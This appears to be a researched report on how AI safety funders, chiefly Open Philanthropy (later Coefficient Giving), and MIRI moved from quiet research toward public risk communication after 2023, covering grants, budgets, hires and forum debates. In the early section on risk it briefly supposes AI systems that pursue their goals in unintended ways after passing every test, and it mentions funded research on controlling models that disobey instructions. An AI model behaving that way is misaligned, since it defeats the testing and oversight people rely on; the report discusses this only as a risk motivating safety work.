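# How AI safety funders and organizations changed their approach to public communication after 2023

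## Why AI safety groups avoided publicity before 2023, and how to measure a change

AI safety is a field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing severe harm. It grew from a few small institutes and a few rich donors, and until about 2023 most people in it avoided publicity. They wrote technical papers and long blog posts, talked privately to officials and AI companies, and rarely tried to reach newspapers or voters. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of the same people began to argue that the public should hear about the risks. A funder can say this without spending any money on it, but there have been enough grants, hires, campaigns and closures since then to check who acted on it.

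Below, "AI risk communications" means work meant to tell the public, the press or policymakers about severe risks from advanced AI, such as videos, books, media relations and advertising. "Quiet norms" means the older habit of avoiding such work in favour of research and private persuasion.

### The risk, the people and the money

Severe risk here means harm to the world as a whole, up to human extinction. Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided it into misuse and accidents in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Misuse covers authoritarians or terrorists who get hold of technology that AI has made enormously powerful. Accidents involve systems that pursue the goals their designers gave them in ways nobody intended, perhaps only after passing every test. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example is a factory AI that is told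 to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. Karnofsky ranked job losses lower because they would probably come gradually and do less damage.

Few people worked on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the annual budgets of the two best-known groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, at about $1 million each. The largest gift it recorded was $10 million from Elon Musk to the Future of Life Institute, to distribute as grants to researchers. Much of the field's talent and money came through effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin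 Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The norm of avoiding publicity always had exceptions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014, Rob Miles began making YouTube videos about AI safety in 2017, and Kelsey Piper was covering the subject for Vox from 2018. But these were individual efforts, and the field did not organise around them. In a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one volunteer organiser recalled that the field's thinkers had little faith in the wider public conversation and sometimes discouraged people from broad outreach.

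### The reasons for keeping quiet

The fear most particular to this field was that warnings about powerful AI would speed up its development. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) imagined trying to convince a friend that AI could be hugely powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. You start with the first claim because the second makes no sense without it. But the first is also easier to grasp, so your friend accepts it, misses the second, and rushes to make sure the right country or company builds powerful AI first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant instances but gave no examples, and he worried most about national security officials. He had promoted his own essays on AI only "passively", accepting podcast invitations but never seeking them. At least one public case fits his description. Bostrom's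 book partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026).

A second worry was about reputation. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to crude media coverage. Such coverage could bring premature regulation, and the threat of regulation could turn AI researchers against the subject. People in AI safety needed those researchers and often knew them socially. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that AI safety worked like an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties. People in that position have private as well as strategic reasons to avoid a public quarrel, and it is hard to tell from outside which reasons mattered more.

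Groups also avoided publicity because they feared it would distort their ideas. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's main coordinating body, argued in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* that people who spread complicated ideas should prefer channels that keep the nuance, which the mass media did not. The centre's *Models of Community Building* accordingly recommended less mass media and more personal contact and careful research. *Revisiting EA's media policy* suggests that the centre had followed this policy unofficially well before 2017, and criticizes the movement for adopting it without discussing the costs. Karnofsky took a softer position. He wanted people to spread the message, provided the listener ended up able to defend a reasonable view in a detailed argument, a standard that hardly any advertisement or short video could meet.

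Party politics is less prominent in these early texts, where the feared outcome is bad regulation. The closest argument to a warning about a partisan split came later, when the commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that the field's best assets are its expert credibility and most people's vague support for regulating AI, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. The field had trouble with political camps even while it avoided publicity. A former Biden official said in the same article that Silicon Valley placed effective altruists close to Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil".

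Unlike these arguments, which concern publicity that goes wrong, Open Philanthropy's applies even when a campaign gets what it asked for. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, the funder said it often could not tell whether a policy's long-run effect would be positive or negative, a problem it called "sign uncertainty". Tighter American and European regulation, for example, might reduce catastrophic risk, but it might also give the lead in AI to countries with lower safety standards.

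A footnote gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If a third of the failures caused harm instead, the grant would have a 40% chance of doing nothing, a 20% chance of producing −100 units and the same 40% chance of success. The expected value would fall to 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. A funder with a minimum return per dollar may well reject this grant, even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected value would be zero.

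Open Philanthropy reported meeting this problem more often in AI governance than in technical research, so the rule favoured research. It listed 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 with some AI governance purpose, mostly to universities and think tanks. The rule did not forbid advocacy, which means arguing for a policy and trying to persuade decision-makers to adopt it. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund advocacy for goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in AI systems, but said it had no concrete list of such goals yet. The rule was not absolute, since the listed grants include one made in 2017 to OpenAI, a company building the technology, and it is hard to see how anyone could have been sure that grant would do more good than harm.

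Some people in the field criticized the case for silence before ChatGPT could have changed many minds. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) described something close to a taboo on trying to slow AI development and responded to the reasons people gave for it. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, rejected the claim that ordinary people could never follow the argument, saying she had explained it to Uber drivers, a makeup artist and her therapist without much trouble. She also rejected the claim that campaigning would betray friends in the AI companies, because many AI researchers also thought the danger was real and nobody has a right to endanger the world undisturbed. Her anecdotes show that strangers will listen politely, but not that a mass campaign would work, and the defenders of silence had not tested their claims either.

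Some of the criticism came later, from experts in the field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of them about broad questions of strategy. They said the field's mistakes included overly theoretical arguments and insularity. One of them, the former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher Richard Ngo, said that outsiders had trouble trusting a community that relied so heavily on fundraising and back-room deals.

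Several people in the LessWrong discussion also offered a more mundane explanation for why the groups avoided publicity. They said the field was tiny, its few capable people already had useful things to do, and for fifteen years the public had cared far more about health care and the economy.

### What 2023 changed

ChatGPT gave the public a reason to care about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and heads of the leading AI companies signed it. The British government put millions of pounds into AI safety and held an international summit in November. All this weakened the fear that publicity would alert people to AI and lead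 them to build it faster. In January 2023, a reader replying to Karnofsky had already argued that one more post about AI safety was unlikely to have that effect, because everyone on LinkedIn was looking at posts about ChatGPT. The worries about distortion and sign uncertainty remained, because they had never depended on public ignorance.

### Why lobbying money is scarcer than research money

American tax law also shapes what AI safety groups can do. Most of them are 501(c)(3) organisations, the ordinary kind of US charity. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, but the law limits their lobbying and bars them from backing candidates. Under the spending test that many charities choose, a charity may spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying and a falling share after that, up to a maximum of $1 million a year. For a group that spends $50 million, that maximum is 2% of its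 spending. Only a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which asks citizens to press their representatives. The rest is for direct lobbying, where the group meets decision-makers itself.

A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but gifts to it are not deductible. For a donor who saves 35 cents in tax on each dollar of charitable giving, giving a dollar to research costs 65 cents, while giving a dollar to a lobbying group costs the full dollar. Money already inside a private foundation is even harder to use for lobbying, because the law penalises foundations for grants earmarked for that purpose. Election spending usually goes through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them.

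The tax code does not explain a shortage of money for communications, or why a funder would pay for research but not for videos. A video or book that explains the danger without urging anyone to support a particular bill is ordinary charitable work, and a 501(c)(3) can spend as much on it as its donors will fund.

### The main funders

The figures below come from the 1 November update of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is a small grantmaking platform that tracks larger ones, and it warns that many of its numbers are best guesses.

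| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B (plan) | Public grant lists; the plan covers all catastrophic risks, not only AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M (estimate) | The foundation has published no list of AI safety grantees |
| Longview Philanthropy, adviser to large donors | $60M (approximate) | $200M (target) | A staff member's post; a hiring page since removed |
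| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M (upper limit) | The limit covers all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled European fund | no annual figure | $100M (target) | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Its own totals, with three smaller rounds still to come |
| Lightcone Commons, which began in 2026 | $0 | $45M (forecast) | Its own forecast for its first round |
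| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | $40M (estimate) | Private communications for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M (estimate) | The 2025 figure is from its announcement |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M (approximate) | A grants database; money left when the old fund closed |

Coefficient Giving accounts for roughly 73% of the 2025 column and 55% of the 2026 column, though these shares are inexact because some money appears in more than one row. The donors also overlap. SFF began as a vehicle for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, but Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main 2026 round, and both men are backing Lightcone Commons. One donor's caution or change of mind can therefore show up in several places at once. The table excludes the Future of Life Institute, which has eight grants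 worth $7.08 million listed for 2025.

The growth may not last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. If they do, a crash in the AI industry would shrink AI safety budgets.

### Four measures of change

The first thing to check is the share of funding that goes to AI risk communications. Nearly every budget in the table is rising, so a funder could double its spending on videos without increasing their share of its budget. The share can be hard to determine because funders often give general support to groups that do both research and media work, and the recipient decides how to divide the money.

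The staff measure covers whether groups hire press officers, video producers, organisers and lobbyists or more researchers, and whether those hires stay. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. The episode showed an interest in public outreach but little tolerance for that kind of rhetoric.

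A group can also communicate more while becoming vaguer about the risks, so its message should be checked separately, by looking at whether it names extinction or loss of control in public or talks only about jobs, children and data centres. Groups have a reason to prefer the latter topics. Transformer cites a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI, in every demographic. Sherman, for one, defends taking "side roads" to reach people. That may well be good tactics, but a campaign that never goes on to discuss catastrophe has not ended the earlier silence about it.

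Openness means publishing grants and the reasons for them, and funders vary widely in how much they do this. Everything on Manifund's own platform is public, while the Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no itemised accounts. Coefficient Giving keeps a public database, but as of November 2026 it omitted a $160 million grant that the funder had announced in July. A gap of that size could hide a large move into communications or make a small one look bigger.

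## Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving: the largest funder's policy on communications

Open Philanthropy did not set out its policy on AI risk communications in one document, so the policy has to be inferred from a handful of grants, forum comments by two of its staff, an essay asking other donors for help and, from the end of 2025, two job advertisements. The funder's spending on AI safety grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so its spending on communications probably grew too. It is harder to tell whether communications spending grew faster than the rest.

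### The first grants

In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy recommended $288,000 for a new AI Safety Communications Centre to help people in AI safety with their communications and put journalists in touch with experts. The date comes from Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a copy of the funder's grant record. The Centre was roughly a press office for the whole field. It could help reporters who were already writing about AI, but this role was narrower than a campaign to reach the public. It is unclear what became of the Centre.

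A larger sum went to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems trustworthy. Good Ventures lists $2,420,253 over two years to expand the group's communications and outreach. The description does not name an audience, and "outreach" in this field can mean talking to other researchers, so the grant may have paid for little that the general public would see. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI* also mentions outreach in its record of a $1.8 million grant from April 2024, but that money paid for events and programmes classed as field building, which means drawing more people into AI safety work.

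Open Philanthropy was willing to fund popular video. Longterm Wiki lists three grants to Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about science: $2.6 million in December 2021, $3 million in March 2022 and $1.7 million in May 2023. The grants total $7.3 million, nearly three times the two AI communications grants combined, and most of the money came before ChatGPT. Nothing in the record identifies them as grants about AI. Open Philanthropy made them while Karnofsky was still warning about publicity for AI, which suggests that its caution had more to do with the subject than with the medium.

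### A grantmaker's opinions in December 2023

In December 2023 a critic pointed out in an online discussion that Open Philanthropy did not seem to fund the main groups doing public work on AI, and that nobody outside knew why. The critic asked which communications projects its staff had backed, which they had turned down, and what they thought of several named groups. Trevor Levin, of Open Philanthropy's AI Governance and Policy team, replied, strongly emphasizing that he was speaking in a personal capacity.

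Levin agreed that the funder had published less of its thinking than would be ideal. He said an increasingly adversarial environment limited how open the funder could be without undermining its partners' work. That may be a good reason, but outsiders could not check it, and applicants still had to guess what the funder wanted.

The advocacy Levin could name that Open Philanthropy had funded was expert work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and Sam Hammond, an economist who writes about AI policy. He said the funder chose them because they had a record of getting policy ideas across to key audiences and understood the technical problems. He added that he was personally excited about more projects than he thought Open Philanthropy should fund, partly because its bar was higher and partly because it was sometimes the wrong donor.

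He liked much of what the louder groups were doing. He thought the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, had complemented each other in Europe. The institute's pause letter started a public argument, and The Future Society then had more productive conversations with policymakers who had followed that argument. He also thought the Center for AI Policy, a young Washington group that later closed for lack of money, was doing good work and learning quickly.

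Levin was less enthusiastic about ControlAI, a campaign group that had attacked "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise to take stronger precautions as their models become more dangerous. He agreed that the policies were insufficient, but ControlAI had also called them counterproductive, and he feared that this would discourage companies from adopting them.

He was least sure about campaigns for a pause. He approved of a protest at which activists gave Meta employees copies of a research paper, and he thought it was really good to make people aware that AI could be catastrophic. But he worried that these activists sometimes overstated or simplified their claims. He thought that whether a pause was a good idea depended on which policy was meant. The public seemed to support a pause, and calling for one might lead to a useful discussion of narrower rules, but it might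 also backfire with the experts policymakers would defer to.

Levin was "very, very nervous" about winning short-term victories with bad arguments. He wanted advocates to avoid misleading implications as well as false statements, and to be clear about how confident they were. He noted that even Congress had become concerned that AI safety arguments were not rigorous enough, though he disputed most of its examples. He also wanted advocates to keep the issue fairly bipartisan and to avoid further alienating mainstream AI researchers and people who study bias in AI. He thought some of the most useful advocacy looked a lot like research, because it took an idea that only specialists could follow and explained it clearly enough for others to criticise.

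In this answer, Levin repeated several of the old fears, including those about distortion, reputation and political division, but he did not mention the fear that warnings would speed up AI development. He objected to campaigns done badly, so a careful campaign could in principle have satisfied him. But his examples of advocacy that Open Philanthropy had funded included none of the groups the critic had asked about.

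### What Good Ventures would pay for

Open Philanthropy investigated and recommended grants, but most of the money came from Good Ventures, which could reject its recommendations. By late 2024, Good Ventures had stopped funding some organisations, and people in the field were speculating about why.

On 14 November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI Governance and Policy team, tried to correct some of these theories in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said that people couldn't infer the reasons for a refusal from the refusal itself, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Often his colleagues thought a project was good but better suited to another donor. Open Philanthropy advised more than 20 other philanthropists, and over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from sources other than Good Ventures to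 groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that had recently lost Good Ventures' support.

He also said that most of the AI funding had gone to developing talent and to basic research, rather than to advocating specific interventions. He said this was because the team remained very uncertain about how large the risks were, which ones were most worrying, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. This was close to the old problem of sign uncertainty, and it was still leading the team to favour research.

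Muehlhauser was blunter about the AI companies. He thought they were creating enormous risks to humanity, and he said that the funder's grantees criticised them too rarely, although several did so regularly in official communications. When a reader asked for examples, he eventually posted a list of about 30 that a colleague had collected. Nearly all were social media posts by individuals, so the list was better evidence that grantees felt free to speak than that their organisations were criticising the companies. It also mistakenly included two journalists from Future Perfect, the Vox section that covers AI risk. Muehlhauser corrected this and confirmed that Open Philanthropy had not funded Future Perfect.

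Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, objected that Muehlhauser had mostly described Open Philanthropy, when readers needed to know about Good Ventures. Habryka wrote that Good Ventures had accepted almost every recommendation in earlier years, so people could reasonably treat the two as one funder, but that Open Philanthropy was now closer to a middleman. Habryka guessed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so anyone deciding whether to start an organisation had to ask what Good Ventures would fund. Habryka had a stake in the matter because Lightcone received $7.5 million in Open Philanthropy grants in 2022 and 2023, according to Longterm Wiki.

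The only limit that emerged clearly concerned policy work with the political right. Muehlhauser had called AI policy work with conservative audiences urgent and neglected, and said his team recommended it to "several funders". Another commenter noticed that he had not said Good Ventures was one of them. On 19 November Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, and that Good Ventures funded groups that regularly worked with Republicans. Someone asked which kinds of advocacy it would not fund, but got no answer in the thread.

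Muehlhauser denied that this left good projects without money. He said millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, were available for right-of-centre work, but his team had found only a few opportunities that met its bar for funding despite years of searching. Habryka doubted that the team was meeting most of the people who could do such work, and thought its own earlier choices explained why.

Muehlhauser also rejected the 95% figure, particularly for his own team, and cited a large pooled project as a counterexample. Other donors were putting about $20 million a year into the project, and Habryka calculated that if Open Philanthropy deserved half the credit, it had influenced $10 million of that. Good Ventures was giving roughly $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so by his calculation it would take about three such projects every year, or $30 million, to bring Good Ventures'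 share of the money Open Philanthropy influenced down to about 95% (600 ÷ 630).

This is a fair reply about Open Philanthropy as a whole. But Habryka admitted that he could see much less of the AI governance team, where the share might be substantially lower. That team later took charge of communications grants. Without a published breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how much a refusal by Good Ventures would matter to a communications group.

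Neither man said that Good Ventures had ruled out public communications. But Habryka expected Open Philanthropy's judgement to be least reliable where Good Ventures had strong opinions connected with reputation, because the staff could not disagree with their main donor for long. Public campaigns attract attention to whoever pays for them, so if he was right, the staff might have learned not to propose grants for them.

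### The "everyone dies" message

On 3 December 2024 Muehlhauser added a comment about how bluntly people should describe the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been saying that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), everyone dies. He contrasted this with milder phrases common in effective altruism, such as a "worryingly high chance" of disaster, and seemed to think people chose them because they were acceptable in polite company.

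Muehlhauser disagreed about the cause. Speaking for himself, he said that since 2010 he had read the arguments as implying that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He was less sure when he also gave weight to other people's opinions. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone could be about poorly understood technologies in unforeseeable circumstances.

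He then said that people who believed Yudkowsky's version should be encouraged to argue for it "loudly and repeatedly". The greatest barrier to reducing the risk, he wrote, was a lack of political will. He was in charge of the largest funder's AI governance grants, and his position differed sharply from the quiet norms.

But Muehlhauser thought loud argument could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear and AI had automated little of the economy and caused few deaths. He credited most concrete progress to dozens of people who had worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, the companies' scaling policies, export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and some technical research. He saw public argument as a small part of the work, perhaps necessary but far from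 sufficient. That is compatible with a lack of political will being the greatest barrier, since public argument could be a small part of the work and still be the part that was missing. If it was the greatest barrier, though, one would expect the funder to have been looking hard for ways to create political will, and its known grants up to then give little sign of that.

Habryka disputed the examples, saying his best guess, though not a confident one, was that these efforts had on balance done harm. He thought the export controls were helping to drive an arms race with China, and that the scaling policies had delayed regulation that did not depend on companies supervising themselves. He added President Biden's executive order on AI to the list, arguing that it had helped polarise opinion by mixing extinction risk with more politicised short-term issues. He believed secrecy was part of the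 cause, because people who could not state their real motives in public had to attach their proposals to whatever was politically convenient, and the proposals then suffered when the politics changed.

Nobody in the thread settled whether these policies had helped or harmed, and it may be too early to know. But the objection weakens the usual case for private persuasion, because it is just as uncertain whether policies that insiders help bring about do good or harm.

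Another commenter, David Moss, said that listeners could misunderstand either way of speaking. They may take "AI will kill us all" as hyperbole for something milder, or hear "a high risk" and conclude that disaster is very unlikely. Careful wording therefore does not guarantee an accurate impression, which is a problem for anyone who, like Levin, wants campaigners to avoid misleading implications.

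### An appeal to other donors

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, an essay meant to attract new philanthropists. It acknowledged that Good Ventures sometimes passed up opportunities that Open Philanthropy considered outstanding, again giving the example of conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy. Open Philanthropy told outside donors that it could typically recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

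This fits Habryka's account better than Muehlhauser's. If money were plentiful and good projects scarce, someone should already have funded projects this much better than the marginal grant. But part of the advantage comes from who the donor is. A conservative group gains credibility from visibly conservative funders, and a group working on European policy gains it from European ones. Many grantees also want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their funding, so a dollar from elsewhere can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. The essay does not separate these effects, so the multiple cannot measure how much good work Good Ventures was refusing to fund.

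The funder mentioned communications once, writing that progress in AI had increased the political appetite for advocacy and communications and had led to many promising new initiatives, which it did not name. The nine kinds of past success that it described in detail included tests of whether AI models can help with hacking or biological weapons, research on controlling models that do not follow instructions, scholarships and online courses. None was a campaign aimed at the public. The closest was the work of Epoch AI, a research group whose data on AI progress is cited in major newspapers.

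### A grantmaker for communications

Two months later the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, began looking for someone to work full time on funding communications. It described the job in *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications* and justified it by saying that societies could not successfully navigate transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy and society) unless decision-makers and the public understood the challenges much better. The funder had moved from Karnofsky's passive approach to trying to build a whole field's capacity to persuade.

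Most of the work would be proactive. The new grantmaker would think up projects, find people to run them and talk those people into it. The projects might include:

- polling and research on which messages work with which audiences;
- tracking the media and engaging with it;
- building coalitions, and recruiting and training spokespeople;
- media, social media and advertising campaigns.

The person hired would also make quick grants in response to events. Pay for a remote employee in the United States, including a retirement contribution, was about $194,000 at the lower grade and $215,000 at the senior one. The lower grade called for at least five years in communications, advocacy, electoral campaigns or similar work, and the senior grade for at least ten. Coefficient Giving preferred candidates who already knew about the risks from AI but did not require it, which was a concession to professional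 campaigners in a field that had long feared distortion.

In its list of qualities for candidates, the funder treated backfire, an old reason for avoiding publicity, as a risk for an experienced professional to manage. Candidates had to be able to anticipate how communications efforts might go wrong and to handle sensitive situations with care. They would also advise colleagues on how a grant or public statement might look to outsiders.

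Coefficient Giving's December newsletter advertised this job beside another with a similar name, whose holder would explain the funder's own AI work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Comms Officer (AI)*, the duties of that second job included blog posts, explainers, help with journalists and advice on difficult messages in a "politically charged environment". Pay started at about $164,000. The person hired could make the funder more open and might help some important grantees with their communications, but would have no budget for grants.

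Coefficient Giving extended the application deadline for the grantmaking job from 19 January 2026 to 25 January. It hired Samantha Wright, a specialist in reaching large audiences who came from outside AI safety. She started in June, more than three years after the pause letter. According to her Coefficient Giving staff page, she took the job at the senior grade and leads strategic communications grantmaking for the AI Governance and Policy team. She had previously funded climate communications at the Waverley Street Foundation. Before that, she spent over a decade building campaigns in film and social-impact media, most recently as a senior vice president at Participant Media.

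No communications grant made since her arrival is publicly known. That is weak evidence of inactivity, because she had been in the job for only about five months by November and the funder's database lists grants after a delay. Smaller projects can also apply through Coefficient Giving's call for work that builds the field's capacity. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* notice lists a category for media and communication, which covers writing, video and audio with a specific educational goal. Grants average around $300,000, though sizes vary widely. The requirement for thoughtful, evidence-based discussion would suit a documentary or a newsletter better than an advertising campaign.

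A month after Wright arrived, the funder announced a more senior appointment in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Watney would take over US AI policy from Muehlhauser, whose team became AI Governance and International Policy. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Levin had named in 2023 as an example of advocacy worth funding. Watney said that philanthropy should make sure well-vetted ideas are ready and thoughtful people are present when decisions are made. This is still a plan for informing decision-makers, with little about the public. Wright's page gives the old team name, so it is unclear whether Watney or Muehlhauser will oversee her American grants.

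### Over a billion dollars in 2026

By then the budget was growing very fast. In a notice for a hiring round that closed in May, Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to allocate around $1 billion during the year across AI safety and biological risks together. By September AI safety alone was on course to exceed that. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these totals for technical AI safety, security and field building:

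| Year | Committed | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168M | |
| 2025 | $351M | 2.1 times |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1B | at least 2.8 times |

In August 2026 the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking said it was moving quickly mainly because transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and because many new donors might soon appear and the field needed organisations ready to use their money.

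The post gives the size of four AI safety grants. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, receives more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI receives $68 million over three. An initial $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The four grants total at least $308 million, and none is for communications. Epoch's again comes closest, because the funder values Epoch as a public source of facts about AI progress, but Epoch does not campaign, and its new money is for benchmarks, data and economics.

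The four grants are only part of the portfolio, and a funder naturally highlights its largest ones. Coefficient Giving has also supported Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, and videos about AI safety, while Moskovitz has made a gift to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The totals may also leave out some communications work, since the funder's description of them does not mention policy. Manifund's count for 2025 was $58 million higher, perhaps partly for that reason. Still, the post describes at length what the funder is proudest of and wants more of, and it does not mention public communications.

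Slow procedures cannot explain the absence, because Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Tsimerman's grant went through 12 days after the first conversation, and it was more than three times as large as the two early communications grants combined. According to the same post, the main constraint is staff time. Wright's appointment is therefore more significant than a single hire would normally be, because a funder limited more by staff than by money assigned a grantmaker to communications. The staff shortage also limits what she can achieve, at least until she builds a team.

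The grants to the Communications Centre and FAR.AI totaled $2.7 million. Even if the funder had committed all of it in 2024, that would have been about 1.6% of the $168 million for that year. To reach the same share of $1 billion in 2026, Coefficient Giving would have to commit about $16 million to communications, or more than 50 grants of $300,000. A smaller sum could still be several times what it spent before, but communications would make up a smaller share of its funding.

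## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from research to public warning

While Open Philanthropy was making its first small communications grants, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group it had supported for years, reorganised itself around warning the public. MIRI is one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that more intelligent machines would also be more moral. He later decided that this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. Twenty years later it concluded that nobody was likely to finish that research in time and began asking governments to halt development of the most advanced AI.

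### Research behind closed doors

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that the institute would keep most of its results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. Its researchers wanted a theory of AI clear enough to let people build very powerful systems and still direct them safely, but they feared that the same theory might help others build such systems without the safety. MIRI compared this theory to probability theory, which is not enough by itself to recognise a picture of a cat but was central to inventing software that can. Researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought in case they proved dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private.

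MIRI also ruled out outreach. It agreed that well-aimed outreach could be very valuable, but it thought most work on AI safety already consisted of trying to influence other people, so its own time was better spent on the problem. Its secrecy had a different reason, closer to Karnofsky's worry that explaining AI could speed it up. MIRI expected to lose recruits, feedback and donations by staying silent, since donors cannot easily judge work they never see.

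Open Philanthropy paid for much of this research while doubting its value. In 2016, after commissioning reviews from eight academics, it tentatively judged that MIRI's research had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other work it might fund. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave $500,000. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) explains why the funder was now giving $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine-learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and the funder was now less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

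Good Ventures lists another $2.65 million for 2019. The largest grant, $7.7 million over two years, followed in 2020. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the money still due from 2019 would cover roughly 60% of its budget. The four grants total $14.6 million. MIRI could spend the money as it liked, but the funder had assessed it as a research group.

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders thought that the research programme they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. They scaled it back and spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

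### Why persuasion came first

MIRI announced the new plan in January 2024. The plan was based on MIRI's belief that the whole field, including MIRI, was very unlikely to solve alignment before somebody built AI smarter than humans. OpenAI's latest models had been more impressive than some MIRI staff expected. In MIRI's autumn 2023 poll of its researchers, the median estimate was that AI with general human abilities was nine years away.

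If the research needed more time than that, only governments could provide it, by agreeing to stop. MIRI had long considered such an agreement even less likely than a technical solution, but changed its mind because of how people reacted to warnings in 2023. That March, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training large AI systems. According to Stewart (2024), who edits MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted concerned questions at a White House press briefing. In December, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a bipartisan Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking all attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

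MIRI therefore put policy first, with communications as a means to it, and expected research to matter less than either. It thought efforts like these were very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan that it knew of. It also thought that officials who were not yet ready to consider a halt might become ready after some lesser AI disaster, and that having laid the groundwork would help then.

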